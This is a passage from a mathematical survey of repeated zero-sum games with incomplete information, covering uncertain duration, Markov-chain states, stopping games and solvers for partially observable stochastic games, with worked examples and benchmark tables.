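The game also lacks a value if player 2 is very unlikely to know the state. Suppose player 2 knows it with probability 5%, so λ is 0.95. The most player 1 can guarantee is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80, by always playing Top, while the minmax is 0.95. With s = 1, Sorin and Zamir find that maxmin and minmax differ for every λ and r strictly between 0 and 1. The gap shrinks as player 2 becomes less likely to know the state, so an informed player who is nearly sure of the opponent's belief loses little.

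The gap disappears if u is concave or convex. When u is concave, as in Game B, player 1 has no reason to reveal anything and can guarantee λu(r) + (1 − λ)u(s), which equals the minmax. If the two priors in Game B are ¼ and ¾ and equally likely, the value is 3/16. The value would be ¼ if player 2 did not know the prior. When u is convex, as in Game A, player 1 reveals the state completely, so player 2's original belief no longer matters. A gap can arise only when player 1 would want to reveal information at some beliefs and conceal it at others.

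For some λ and r, Sorin and Zamir show that the limit value of their example lies strictly between the maxmin and the minmax.

### Not knowing when the game will end

A player who knows all the payoffs may also not know how many rounds the game will last. Neyman and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, study games whose length is random and independent of the state and the moves. The players may receive signals about the length before and during play. Each player's payoff is the expected total divided by the expected length.

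If the length is uncertain but both players always have the same information about it, the value of any double-sided game of the kind in the previous section still approaches the limit that Mertens and Zamir found for games of known length. The value differs from this limit by at most a constant divided by the square root of the expected length. In Game D at even odds, the value is therefore close to −⅛ whether both players know that there will be 10,000 rounds or both know only that 10,000 is the average.

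Private information about the length can change the value of a long game, but the value stays between the maxmin and the minmax, up to a small error. This is because a strategy that guarantees a payoff in every long enough game does not depend on the length. Neyman and Sorin note that the guarantee therefore also holds when the opponent has private signals about the length. If the maxmin and the minmax are equal, neither player gains in the long run from knowing the length. In Game B, for example, player 1 still averages about ¼ in a long game even if only player 2 knows when it will end.

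Neyman (2009), in *The Value Of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that for any double-sided game and any number between its maxmin and minmax, there is a long finite game with that value in which the players have different information about how long it lasts.

Game D, where the maxmin is −¼ and the minmax is 0, shows how this can happen. Suppose the game has a thousand possible lengths, all equally likely, each a thousand times the one before. Only player 2 knows the true length, and both players care about their average payoff per round. For the first thousandth of the game, player 2 ignores the private fact l and chooses columns that draw out player 1's information. After that, player 2 uses l freely. Player 1 can move player 2's belief only by a limited amount in total and must spread that movement over the thousand possible lengths, so for most lengths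 the belief hardly moves between the end of player 2's wait and the end of the game. Player 2 can then respond to an almost settled belief, as in the argument for the maxmin, and the value is close to −¼.

If only player 1 knows the length, the roles reverse and the value is close to 0. A public lottery over who learns the length gives the values in between. For example, if player 2 learns it with probability 0.8 and player 1 otherwise, the value is about −0.2.

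Knowledge about the length also matters in games with partly common interests. In the prisoners' dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If the number of rounds is common knowledge (both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on), they will betray each other in the last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation In Repeated Games*, showed that an exponentially small departure from this common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible.

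### Asking what the opponent knows

When applying the containment test, it helps to start with the player who seems to know less. The information is one-sided only if the other player knows everything this player has seen, including reports about the state, private moves and news about when the game will end.

A country in arms talks knows its own weapons but may not know what the other side's spies have reported about them. The information is then double-sided, as it is after a secret appraisal. It is also double-sided if the other side has a private deadline.

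In Game E, player 2 loses nothing relative to the minmax by telling player 1 the prior. But if player 1 must commit first, player 2 has no reason to reveal it, because keeping it secret is what holds player 1's payoff to 0.

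## When the hidden state changes during play

So far, chance has drawn the state once, so anything player 1 revealed stayed known. But the hidden state often changes over time, as a firm's costs do. Suppose the state stays the same from one round to the next with probability α and otherwise switches, and only player 1 sees each new state. If α = 0.9 and player 1 reveals that the state is a, and nothing afterward, player 2 assigns state a a probability of 0.9 in the next round, 0.82 in the second and 0.756 in the third. Each round multiplies the distance between this belief and ½ by 2α − 1, which is 0.8 here. After 20 rounds the belief is 0.506, and player 1 can use private knowledge of the state almost as well as if the earlier state had never been revealed.

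Player 2's belief is no longer a martingale, because it drifts back towards even odds between revelations. Its total movement also no longer has the limit that stopped player 1 from profiting from the secret forever.

### Game B with a changing state

*The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* (Renault, 2006) uses Game B to show how hard such games are to solve, even with two states and two actions per player. Two cases are easy. If α = 1, the state is fixed and the long-run value is ¼. If α = ½, chance in effect redraws the state every round, so player 1 always plays the matching row (Top in state a, Bottom in state b) and earns ½.

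*On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information* (Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2005) proves that the value is α/(4α − 1) for α between ½ and ⅔, so it falls from ½ to ⅖ over that range. Marino found the same formula independently. Relabelling the states and actions in every second round turns α into 1 − α, so the case α < ½ needs no separate treatment. A state that switches every round (α = 0) is therefore as predictable as a fixed one (α = 1), and the value is ¼ in both cases.

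Player 1's optimal strategy is greedy. In each round, player 1 maximizes its expected payoff for that round, given player 2's belief, without considering what player 2 will learn. Let m be the probability that player 2 assigns to the less likely state. If the less likely state holds, player 1 plays its matching row. If the more likely state holds, player 1 plays its matching row with probability m/(1 − m). Player 1's expected payoff is then m whichever column player 2 chooses.

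Suppose a is the more likely state. There are two cases:

- With probability m, player 1 plays Top, which proves that the state is a. In the next round, the less likely state is b, with probability 1 − α.
- With probability 1 − m, player 1 plays Bottom. The state was then a with probability (1 − 2m)/(1 − m) and b with probability m/(1 − m). If α is at most ⅔, a becomes the less likely state, with probability [α(1 − 2m) + (1 − α)m]/(1 − m).

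Weighting the two cases gives an expected next value of m equal to α − (4α − 2)m. The long-run average x of m must therefore satisfy x = α − (4α − 2)x, so it is α/(4α − 1).

Player 2 can hold player 1 to this number by remembering only player 1's last row. After Top, player 2 plays Right with probability 2α/(4α − 1), and after Bottom, player 2 plays Left with that probability. At α = ⅔ the probability is 0.8. If player 1 always plays the matching row, player 1 earns 2α/(4α − 1) when the state has just switched and (2α − 1)/(4α − 1) when it has not. The average is (1 − α) × 2α/(4α − 1) + α × (2α − 1)/(4α − 1) = α/(4α − 1). Player 1 can also give up a round's payoff by playing the wrong row, so that player 2 favors the wrong column next time. This earns 2α/(4α − 1) in half of all rounds, which again averages α/(4α − 1). Hörner and colleagues prove that no other plan does better.

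### More persistent states

Player 2's strategy works for every α above ½, so α/(4α − 1) remains an upper bound. Above ⅔, however, player 1's greedy strategy no longer reaches it, because a may still be the more likely state after player 1 plays Bottom. Bressaud and Quas proved in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (2014) that the greedy strategy stays optimal up to α = 0.719 and fails at some α below 0.733. Their computer experiments suggest that it stops being optimal between 0.732 and 0.733. Above that, it is optimal again at isolated values of α, such as α ≈ 0.759, where Hörner and colleagues found that the game's value is about 0.348.

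In a 2018 survey, Renault asked for the value at α = 0.9, and no exact answer seems to have appeared since. The greedy strategy earns slightly less than ¼, so player 1 would do better to ignore the state and earn ¼. The value therefore lies between ¼ and 0.346, the upper bound from player 2's strategy. A short calculation narrows this range considerably.

Let θ be player 2's belief in state a, let d be its distance from ½, and let w = θ(1 − θ), which equals ¼ − d². Player 1 earns w in a round by ignoring the state. Suppose player 1 instead plays Top in state a with probability (1 − θ)(1 + h) and Bottom in state b with probability θ(1 + h). Player 1 then earns w(1 + h) against either column, so h measures how much player 1 uses the state. Player 2 learns about the state from the row, which raises the expected squared distance of the belief from ½ to d² + wh². The possible switch of state then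 multiplies this by 0.8² = 0.64.

For the lower bound, player 1 uses h = 1/9 in every round. This is always feasible because θ stays between 0.1 and 0.9. The average of w settles at about 0.2446, so player 1 earns about 0.272.

For the upper bound, Hörner and colleagues show that player 1 has an optimal strategy that always makes the two columns equally good for player 2. In every round it therefore has the form above for some h. Subtracting 3.125 times the expected increase in the squared distance from the round's payoff gives w(1 + h − 2h²) + 1.125d². The bracket is largest at h = ¼, where it equals 1.125, so this expression is at most 1.125(w + d²) = 9/32. Over a long game, the expected increases in squared distance add up to at most ¼, so their effect on the average is negligible. Player 1 therefore cannot average more than 9/32, or about 0.281.

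| α | Long-run value of Game B |
|---|---|
| ½ | ½ |
| ⅔ | 0.4 |
| 0.759 | 0.348 |
| 0.9 | between 0.272 and 0.281 |
| 1 | ¼ |

### Using information without revealing anything lasting

Renault proved in 2006 that a uniform value exists if the state follows a Markov chain with finitely many states, meaning that the odds of the next state depend only on the current one. He assumed that Player 1 sees each state before acting, that both players see the actions, and that neither player can influence the chain.

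The proof is simple for a chain like the one in Game B with α = ⅔, where any belief drifts back to even odds. Player 2 repeatedly plays an optimal N-round strategy, as in the fixed-state game. Player 1 also plays an optimal N-round strategy, then ignores the state for a few rounds until player 2's belief has almost returned to even odds, and starts again. Both players can therefore guarantee about the same number, which does not depend on the prior.

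The general case mixes long-term and short-term information. Suppose the state either switches back and forth between a and b or stays at c forever. Whether the state is c is long-term information, because what player 2 learns about it stays valid. Whether the state is currently a or b is short-term information, which soon goes out of date. Renault calls a strategy non-revealing if it teaches player 2 nothing about the long-term part, even if it uses the short-term part. If u is redefined as the value of the infinite game in which player 1 must play such a strategy, the long-run value is again cav u.

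Renault shows that the value of the game stays the same even if player 1 learns the entire sequence of states before round 1.

A changing state need not stop player 1 from revealing lasting information only in part. In Game C with a fixed state at even odds, player 1 got a payoff of 1 by moving player 2's belief to ¾ or ¼. If the state instead switches with the same probability in both directions, player 1 can still guarantee an expected payoff of 1. Before round 1, player 1 secretly decides either to play the row matching the current state in every round, with probability ¾, or always to play the other row. The right column then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2 × ¾ − 2 × ¼ = 1. Player 2's belief about the current state always stays between ¼ and ¾, so the other two columns give at least 4 × ¼ = 1. Player 2 learns from every change of row that the state has switched, but not which state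 it has switched to.

*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) finds this pattern in general for two-state games with discounted payoffs and very short rounds. Player 1's best strategy alternates between staying silent, which lets player 2's belief about the state drift, and revealing information, which keeps the belief out of ranges where player 1 does badly by staying silent. When the belief drifts to the edge of such a range, player 1 holds it there by revealing a little at a time, until it jumps to the other side at a random moment.

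In their version of Game B, state b is permanent once it occurs. Since u is concave, player 1 never reveals any information and earns u evaluated at the current belief, which falls towards 0. If state a ends at the same rate as the players discount the future, the value when the two states are initially equally likely is 1/6, compared with 1/4 for a fixed state. In Game A, player 1 reveals the state at every moment and earns 0, as before.

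*The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* proves that the limit value still exists if each player privately sees a separate, independent chain. When the chains have no transient states and no cycles, the limit solves the Mertens-Zamir equations, with u replaced by the limit value of a game in which neither player may reveal long-term information. A uniform value need not exist, since Game D, the special case in which neither chain moves, has none.

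### Who controls the state

The players may also influence the state. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* gives an example with the payoffs of Game B. If player 1 plays Top in state a, the state remains a. After any other move, the state is redrawn, with a and b equally likely. When the odds are even, player 1 plays the matching row and earns ½. Half the time this is Top, which reveals state a and keeps it there. Player 1 then has to play Bottom to trigger a new draw, earning 0 that round. Two thirds of all rounds begin at even odds, so player 1 averages ⅓, which is the value of the game.

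The paper proves that a uniform value exists in the setting from the first section, where player 1 is fully informed and player 2's actions do not influence the state. Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel extended the result to games where player 1 is better informed than player 2 but may not see the state. The condition on player 2's actions matters because it lets player 2 switch at any time to a strategy that is optimal for the coming rounds, however badly player 2 has played so far.

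According to Renault's survey, Sorin showed in 1984 that games with one-sided information may have no uniform value if the players' moves change the state. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2004) proved that a uniform value exists if only the informed player's moves change the state, and gave a counterexample in which only the uninformed player's moves do.

A simple game, here called Game F, shows how the value can disappear. The hidden fact is a or b with equal probability, and only player 1 knows which. In each round that player 2 waits, player 1 earns 1 for playing the matching row and 0 otherwise. At any time, player 2 can instead guess a or b. From then on, player 1 earns 0 in every round if the guess is right and 2 if it is wrong.

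Player 1 can guarantee ⅔ by choosing the matching row with probability ⅔ at the start, and the other row otherwise, then repeating that row every round. After Top, player 2 believes in a with probability ⅔. Player 2 then loses ⅔ per round by waiting, ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ by naming a, and more by naming b. Player 1 cannot guarantee more than ⅔, because if player 2 knows the strategy, player 2 can wait until the belief settles, then name the more likely fact if its probability is above ⅔ and keep waiting otherwise.

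Player 2, however, cannot hold player 1 to ⅔. Suppose player 1 knows player 2's strategy and plays Top in both cases until player 2 is almost certain never to name anything as long as Top continues. If player 2 has already named something, player 1 earns 0 in one case and 2 in the other, an average of 1. If not, let r be the probability that player 2 would eventually name b if player 1 switched to Bottom for good. There are again two cases:

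- If the fact is b, player 1 switches and earns at least 1 − r.
- If the fact is a, player 1 earns 1 by continuing with Top or 2r by switching, and chooses whichever is larger.

The average of the two is smallest at r = ½, where it is ¾. The minmax is therefore at least ¾, while the maxmin is ⅔, so Game F has no uniform value.

If player 2 could name a different fact in each round, or go back to waiting, this would be an ordinary one-sided repeated game with value cav u(½) = ⅔. The gap exists only because player 2 must choose permanently, based on evidence that player 1 may have faked.

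### Patience and the speed of convergence

Renault's 2006 proof gives no useful bound on how fast the values of finite games approach the long-run value. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (Shaiderman, December 2025) gives such a bound for discounted games, starting from a simpler model called Markovian persuasion. In this model, a sender watches a changing state and sends signals to a receiver, who knows the rule the sender follows. In each round the receiver takes the best action for the current belief, and the sender wants to influence that action.

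Shaiderman first shows that if the receiver's initial belief matches the long-run frequencies of the states, a more patient sender, who gives more weight to future rounds, never gets a higher average payoff. The proof adds a chance that the receiver forgets all past signals, which returns the belief to the long-run frequencies and restarts the game. A sender whose receiver forgets often is in the same position as an impatient sender, and Shaiderman shows that more frequent forgetting never hurts the sender.

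The second result concerns aperiodic chains that can move from every state to every other. Let δ be the weight of each round relative to the one before. As δ approaches 1, the error shrinks faster than (1 − δ)^c for every c below 1. The corresponding bound for a fixed state is of order √(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9999, or about 10,000 rounds, √(1 − δ) is 0.01 and (1 − δ)^0.9 is about 0.00025, though each bound also includes a constant.

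Both results carry over to Renault's Markov chain games. A changing state therefore gives player 1 a higher long-run payoff in Game B, but it also means that a very patient player 1 gains little from the game being finite. Whether similar bounds hold when both players have private information is an open question.

### Choosing when to stop

In some games the only decision is when to end the game. For example, some financial contracts let either side end them early, and the issuer pays more for doing so. *Dynkin Games with Incomplete and Asymmetric Information* (De Angelis, Ekström and Glover, 2018) studies such a game in continuous time. Both players watch a randomly moving quantity, such as a price, but only one of them knows its drift, the average rate at which it rises or falls. When either player stops, the informed player pays the other an amount that depends on the quantity, and pays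 at least as much if the informed player is the one who stops.

The uninformed player learns from the price and from seeing that the other player has not yet stopped. Suppose the drift is high or low with equal probability, and the informed player would certainly stop now if it were high. If the informed player does not stop, the uninformed player knows that the drift is low. If instead the informed player would stop with probability 0.2 when the drift is high, and never when it is low, not stopping lowers the belief in a high drift only to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

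The informed player must therefore randomise when to stop, for the same reason that player 1 randomises between rows in Game C. In De Angelis, Ekström and Glover's solution, the informed player stops at random at just the rate needed to keep a measure of the other player's belief from crossing a boundary. The uninformed player stops when this measure reaches a second boundary, and does not need to randomise because they have no secret to hide.

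De Angelis, Palczewski and Smith (2025), in *Martingale Theory for Dynkin Games with Asymmetric Information*, describe optimal play for almost any division of information between the players, including double-sided information. Under mild conditions, these games have a value if the players may randomise and neither gains by being the first to stop. Each player has to estimate the opponent's stopping rule from their own information, so the two players generally disagree about what the rest of the game is worth. Their estimates need to agree only on average at the start.

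## Private histories and how such games are solved

In most of the games so far, both players see every move, so the only private information comes from chance draws. If each player also receives private signals during play, private information accumulates. A player who chooses one of two actions and then sees one of two private signals has four possible private histories after one round, 16 after two and more than a million after ten. A strategy must specify what to do after each of them.

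In 2023, Ouyang and colleagues pointed to a further difficulty. Actions can reveal private information, so what a player should believe in round 10 depends on the strategies both players used in rounds 1 to 9. Solving the game backwards from the last round therefore requires beliefs that depend on earlier strategies, which are still unknown. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis explain in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2015) that the problem disappears if private information does not affect later payoffs, for example because chance redraws all of it in each round.

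With one-sided information, player 1 can work out what player 2 believes, given player 1's own strategy. When both players have private signals, player 1 has to estimate what player 2 has seen. Player 2's next move also depends on what player 2 thinks player 1 has seen, so player 1 has to estimate that too, and so on.

### A prisoner's dilemma with private signals

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how quickly this becomes a problem. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets −1. After each round, each player receives a private signal of the other's move, which is wrong one time in ten. The players learn their payoffs only at the end, and each round counts 5/6 as much as the one before.

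If the players could see each other's moves, each could threaten to betray forever if the other betrayed once. Suppose they try this with private signals, and player 1 gets a bad signal in round 1. Player 2 was certain to cooperate in that round, so player 1 knows that the signal was wrong. Player 2 has probably seen a good signal and will cooperate again, so player 1 does better to ignore the bad signal than to start betraying forever. But if both players ignore bad signals in round 1, neither is punished for betraying in that round, so the threat does not deter it.

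A bad signal in round 2 means something different from one in round 1. Suppose player 1 has cooperated twice and seen a good signal followed by a bad one. With probability 0.1, player 2 received a wrong signal in round 1 and began to punish. The probability of a bad signal caused by real punishment is therefore 0.1 × 0.9, and the probability of one caused by an error is 0.9 × 0.1, so player 1 thinks it equally likely that player 2 cooperated or betrayed. To interpret one signal, player 1 has to estimate what player 2 saw a round earlier, and player 2 has to do the same for player 1.

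In 2002, Michele Piccione and, separately, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found equilibria that avoid these calculations. Each player's strategy keeps the opponent indifferent between cooperating and betraying, whatever has happened. Game theorists call such strategies belief-free.

In this example, each player cooperates in round 1 and after every good signal, and tosses a coin after a bad one. Betraying saves player 2 a cost of 1 in the current round, but it lowers player 1's chance of a good signal from 0.9 to 0.1. Player 1's probability of cooperating in the next round then falls from 0.95 to 0.55, so player 2 loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in that round, which is worth 1 after discounting. The gain and the loss cancel in every round, whatever player 2 knows or believes. Always betraying and always cooperating both earn player 2 a weighted average of 1.875 per round, close to the 2 from perfect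 cooperation.

Every reply to this strategy is equally good, so using the same strategy is a best reply, and neither player has to guess what the other has seen. But indifferent players have no positive reason to randomize as the strategy prescribes. Their indifference also depends on the exact error rate. With this degree of patience, no such strategy can support cooperation if the signals are right less than 70% of the time, because even always betraying after a bad signal would be too weak a punishment.

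Another way to stop the regress is to have each player assume that the opponent's estimate is the same as their own. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026) do this in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, for zero-sum games in which two players control the same dynamic system and each has only noisy private measurements of it. Each player keeps a single running estimate of the system's state and acts in proportion to it.

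Even then, the opponent's hidden moves affect the error in each estimate, so the best estimation method depends on the strategies. The algorithm therefore alternates between a forward pass, which finds the best estimates for given strategies, and a backward pass, which finds the best strategies for given estimates. The result is only an approximate equilibrium, because proportional rules are not optimal in general. The assumption of equal estimates is harder to justify when the players' measurements differ greatly in quality.

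### Virtual players and the shared belief

The common-information method keeps all beliefs exact. It replaces each player with a virtual player who sees only the common information. In each round, the virtual player chooses a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every private history the real player might have. The real player then applies the prescription to their actual private history.

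Suppose states a and b are equally likely, and each player receives a private report of the state before round 1. Each report is right with probability 0.8, and the errors are independent. The players move in round 1, see both moves, and move again in round 2. For round 1, virtual player 1 might choose the rule "Top if the report is a, Bottom if it is b" without knowing the report.

The two games are equivalent, because any strategy for the real player amounts to one rule for each possible common history, and vice versa. A guarantee proved for either game therefore holds for the other. The new game has symmetric information, since neither virtual player knows anything the other does not. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a version for discounted games with no fixed end, in which virtual players choose at random among deterministic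 rules.

The shared belief is the probability distribution over the state and both players' private histories, given the common information. In the example it covers eight combinations, since there are two states and two possible reports for each player. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each round, using both the players' moves and the rules by which they chose them.

| Rules in round 1 | Probability of state a | Probability that player 1's report was a | Probability that player 2's report was a |
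|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignored their reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 played Top only on report a, player 2 ignored the report | 0.8 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Player 1 played Top only on report b, player 2 ignored the report | 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Player 1 played Top only on report a, player 2 played Left only on report a | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |

Each player still forms a private view by combining the shared belief with their own report. Suppose player 2 received report b, ignored it in round 1, and saw player 1 play Top. Player 2 then believes state a has probability 0.2 if player 1 also ignored their own report, 0.5 if player 1 played Top only on report a, and 0.06 if player 1 played Top only on report b. Player 2's best move in round 2 can therefore depend on which rule player 1 used in round 1, although player 2 saw only the move.

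This also ends the regress. If both players know the rules, both can calculate the shared belief and use it to work out every view the other might hold and how likely each one is. Beliefs about beliefs can be calculated from the same eight numbers.

### Kartik and Nayyar's bounds

The real players see the moves but not the rules behind them. Kartik and Nayyar therefore study an expanded game, in which the virtual players can also see all the rules used so far. The shared belief π then contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, and the virtual players can solve it backwards from the last round:

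V_t(π) = max over γ₁, min over γ₂ of [ G(π, γ₁, γ₂) + expected value of V_{t+1}(π′) ].

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the two rules, G is the expected payoff of the round, and π′ is the updated belief. This is the recursive formula for fixed states with the shared belief in place of player 2's belief. A second version takes the minimum over γ₂ first and then the maximum over γ₁. Together, they give the maxmin and the minmax of the expanded game, which lie between those of the original:

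maxmin ≤ expanded maxmin ≤ expanded minmax ≤ minmax.

If player 1 commits to a plan that ignores the earlier rules, a player 2 who knows this plan can work out all the rules, so seeing them does not help. Player 1 can therefore guarantee at least as much in the expanded game as in the original, and has additional plans that respond to player 2's earlier rules. The same argument with the players exchanged gives the inequality for the minmax.

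In general, the calculation gives only an upper bound on the payoff player 1 can guarantee and a lower bound on the payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to. If the original game has a value, all four numbers are equal and the calculation gives that value exactly. Every finite game with a fixed number of rounds has a value if the players remember all their own signals and moves.

Knowing the value does not tell a player how to play, because the optimal plans in the expanded game may respond to rules that a real player cannot see. Earlier common-information methods avoided this problem by assuming that the shared belief does not depend on the strategies. Kartik and Nayyar note that this assumption fails even in simple cases, such as when the players share all their information two rounds late.

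### When one player knows everything the other knows

The results are stronger if player 1 sees the state and also knows everything player 2 has seen and done. Both players may influence the state, and player 2 may see only a noisy signal of it and of player 1's actions. Kartik and Nayyar prove that such a game always has a value when the number of rounds is fixed, and that calculating the value also gives player 1 an optimal strategy.

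Since player 2 has no private history, the shared belief is player 2's belief about the state. Player 1 can always calculate it, because updating it requires only player 1's rule and player 2's action and signal, all of which player 1 knows. Kartik and Nayyar also show that player 1 can play optimally using only the current state and the shared belief, without remembering earlier states or moves. Player 2 does not know player 1's rule and so needs a different method, such as the dual game.

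As with a fixed state, the value is a concave function of the belief. Kartik and Nayyar show that it is made up of finitely many flat pieces (and call it convex, because their player 1 minimises). In the two-round Game B, for example, the total value is the smallest of four expressions:

2p, (1 + p)/2, 1 − p/2 and 2 − 2p.

At even odds this gives ¾, as before. Each expression comes from one of player 2's plans. For example, if player 2 always plays Left, player 1 can get 1 in both rounds in state a but nothing in state b, for an expected total of 2p.

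A computer can therefore store the value as a list of lines or, with more states, of flat surfaces. The list may grow quickly, so Kartik and Nayyar suggest an approximation. The program picks a sample of beliefs, calculates the value at each by solving a convex optimisation problem, and fits a limited number of flat pieces to the results. It then uses the fitted function to repeat the process for the previous round. More sample beliefs should give a better approximation but take longer, and Kartik and Nayyar leave the exact trade-off open.

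### Value iteration over the uninformed player's belief

Computer scientists call these games one-sided partially observable stochastic games and usually study them with discounted payoffs and no fixed end. A program can solve them by value iteration, which starts with a rough guess of the value at every belief and applies the recursive formula repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, 44 passes reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size.

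In 2023, Karel Horák and colleagues published a solver designed to avoid wasting computation on beliefs that good play never reaches. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the true value at each belief. It simulates play from the starting belief, moving towards beliefs where the bounds are far apart, then works backwards and improves both bounds at the visited beliefs. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is small enough.

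*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) applies this solver to a game in which an attacker can falsify an agent's observations within set limits. Only the attacker knows the true state, so the private information is one-sided. Earlier work mostly assumed that both sides act only on what they currently see. An agent that remembers past observations can do better because it can notice patterns in the false ones, so the attacker must avoid creating such patterns.

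In this game the attacker moves before the agent, but the solver requires simultaneous moves, so Kaplowitz and colleagues split each round into two and give the player who is not moving a dummy action. They prove that in some of these games no single strategy for the agent is optimal for every starting distribution of states, even if the agent remembers everything. The solver therefore finds a strategy for one given starting distribution. They tested it on small games with known solutions, and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 periods ahead.

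### Occupancy states

When both players have private histories, neither player's belief fully describes the situation. Recent solvers use the occupancy state, the probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' full histories that results from the strategies used so far. Neither player can see the occupancy state during play, but a planner who works out both strategies before the game begins can calculate it. The rules the planner chooses for a round determine the next occupancy state, so the planner can again work backwards.

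The difficulty is that the number of possible private histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With two actions and two private signals per player, there are 16 pairs of histories after one round and more than a million after five. The planner also has to find good rules for each occupancy state, and player 2 has many possible replies. If player 2 has 16 possible private histories and two actions, player 2 has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic rules. In a 2023 solver by Aurélien Delage and colleagues, each of these could add a constraint to the optimisation problem for player 1's rule.

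*ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2024) removes most of these constraints by writing the value in a form that lets player 2's best reply be worked out separately for each private history. The number of constraints then grows in proportion to the number of histories rather than exponentially. The algorithm keeps a sample of occupancy states, improves the value at each, and adds new states that are far from those already in the sample.

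They tested the method on five standard games with 2 to 10 rounds. In Adversarial Tiger, for example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and players can listen for it or open a door. With 10 rounds, the three versions of the program found values between −1.98 and −2, and the fastest took about ten minutes. The 2023 solver could only place the value between −42 and 24.6. CFR+, a method best known from poker programs, repeatedly plays the game against itself and gradually shifts towards the actions that would have done better, but it ran out of memory.

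A player cannot safely follow an optimal plan for the occupancy state, because the plan takes both players' rules as given. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, give each player a planner who knows only that player's own rules. For player 1, this planner tracks the occupancy set, which contains one occupancy state for every sequence of rules that player 2 might have used. In the example with two reports, if player 1 plays Top only on report a, player 1 has to allow for player 2 either ignoring the report or following it. The planner chooses player 1's rules for the worst case in the set.

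The two players' occupancy sets have exactly one occupancy state in common, the true one. Escudie and colleagues prove that the game between the two planners has the same value as the original game, and that its equilibria correspond to equilibria of the original. Their program measures a strategy by its exploitability, which is how far the strategy's payoff against the best possible reply falls short of the game's value.

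The results below come from the version of the program that discards redundant sample points, run with a two-hour time limit. Each entry gives the value found, then the exploitability.

| Game | Rounds | 2025 occupancy method | 2023 solver | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger | 5 | −0.95; 0.00 | out of time | −0.95; 0.03 |
| Matching Pennies | 5 | 0.78; 0.00 | 0.80; 0.01 | 0.80; 0.01 |
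| Competitive Tiger | 7 | −0.15; 0.02 | out of time | out of memory |
| Recycling | 7 | 0.49; 0.02 | out of time | out of memory |
| Pursuit-evasion, 2 × 2 grid | 4 | −28.00; 1.00 | out of time | out of memory |

The pursuit-evasion game was the hardest. The two other versions of the program found values of −22 and −26 there, with exploitabilities of 37 and 48, so their strategies guaranteed almost nothing useful. For games of 10 rounds, the program still found values, but measuring the exploitability took too long. The exploitability is formally guaranteed to fall to zero as the sample of points becomes denser, but this guarantee does not cover the version in the table, because discarding points can add errors.

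The planner still has to choose both players' rules for a round at the same time. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) identifies this as the main barrier to larger games and replaces the simultaneous choice with a sequence of choices.

### Solving the game for one player at a time

*Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, October 2026) simplifies the problem by considering it from one player's viewpoint. To find player 1's best guaranteed payoff, player 1 must do well against a player 2 who knows player 1's strategy. To choose a best reply, this player 2 needs only a joint belief over the hidden state and player 1's private history. If two of player 2's private histories lead to the same belief, the best reply is the same after both.

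In the example with two reports, suppose player 1 plays Top only on report a, player 2 ignores the report, and player 1 then plays Top. Player 2 now knows that player 1's report was a and has one of two beliefs. With probability 0.68, player 2's own report was also a, and player 2 believes the state is a with probability 0.94. With probability 0.32, player 2's report was b, and that belief is 0.5. These two beliefs and their probabilities are enough to plan player 1's next rule.

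The resulting game closely resembles a one-sided one. Player 1's private history serves as the hidden state, and a virtual opponent acts on a belief about it. Player 1 has the same strategies as in the original game, and each earns the same payoff against the best reply to it, so player 1's maxmin problem is unchanged. For a fixed strategy of player 1, the worst-case payoff is also linear in the probabilities of player 2's beliefs, which makes it easier to store.

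The simpler game does not, however, give player 2 a safe strategy. The virtual opponent's beliefs are correct only if player 1 follows the known strategy, and the real player 2 cannot be sure of that. In Game B at even odds, for example, if player 1 picks a row by coin toss in every round, either column gives player 1 an average of ¼ per round, so always playing Left is a best reply. But if player 2 did always play Left, player 1 could switch to Top and earn ½ per round.

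To find both players' strategies, the program therefore sets up two such games, one for each player, and works on them together. It starts with a strategy for each player, follows the occupancy states these strategies produce, and looks for a better rule for each player at each step. It mixes the new rule into the old strategy instead of replacing the old strategy entirely, and keeps a small amount of random exploration. Under certain conditions on the step sizes and errors, the strategies converge to an equilibrium.

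The new method is most useful in long games. In Mabc, where two transmitters share one channel, it reached an exploitability of 0.03 in a game of 100 rounds. CFR+ took about five times as long and reached only 0.2, and the 2025 method ran out of time. In Recycling with 100 rounds, the new method's exploitability was 0.68, which is a large error for a game with a value of about 4.9, but CFR+ did worse, at 2. In Adversarial Tiger with 10 rounds, the 2025 method did better, with an exploitability of 0.18 against the new method's 0.24.

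### Pursuit games in real time

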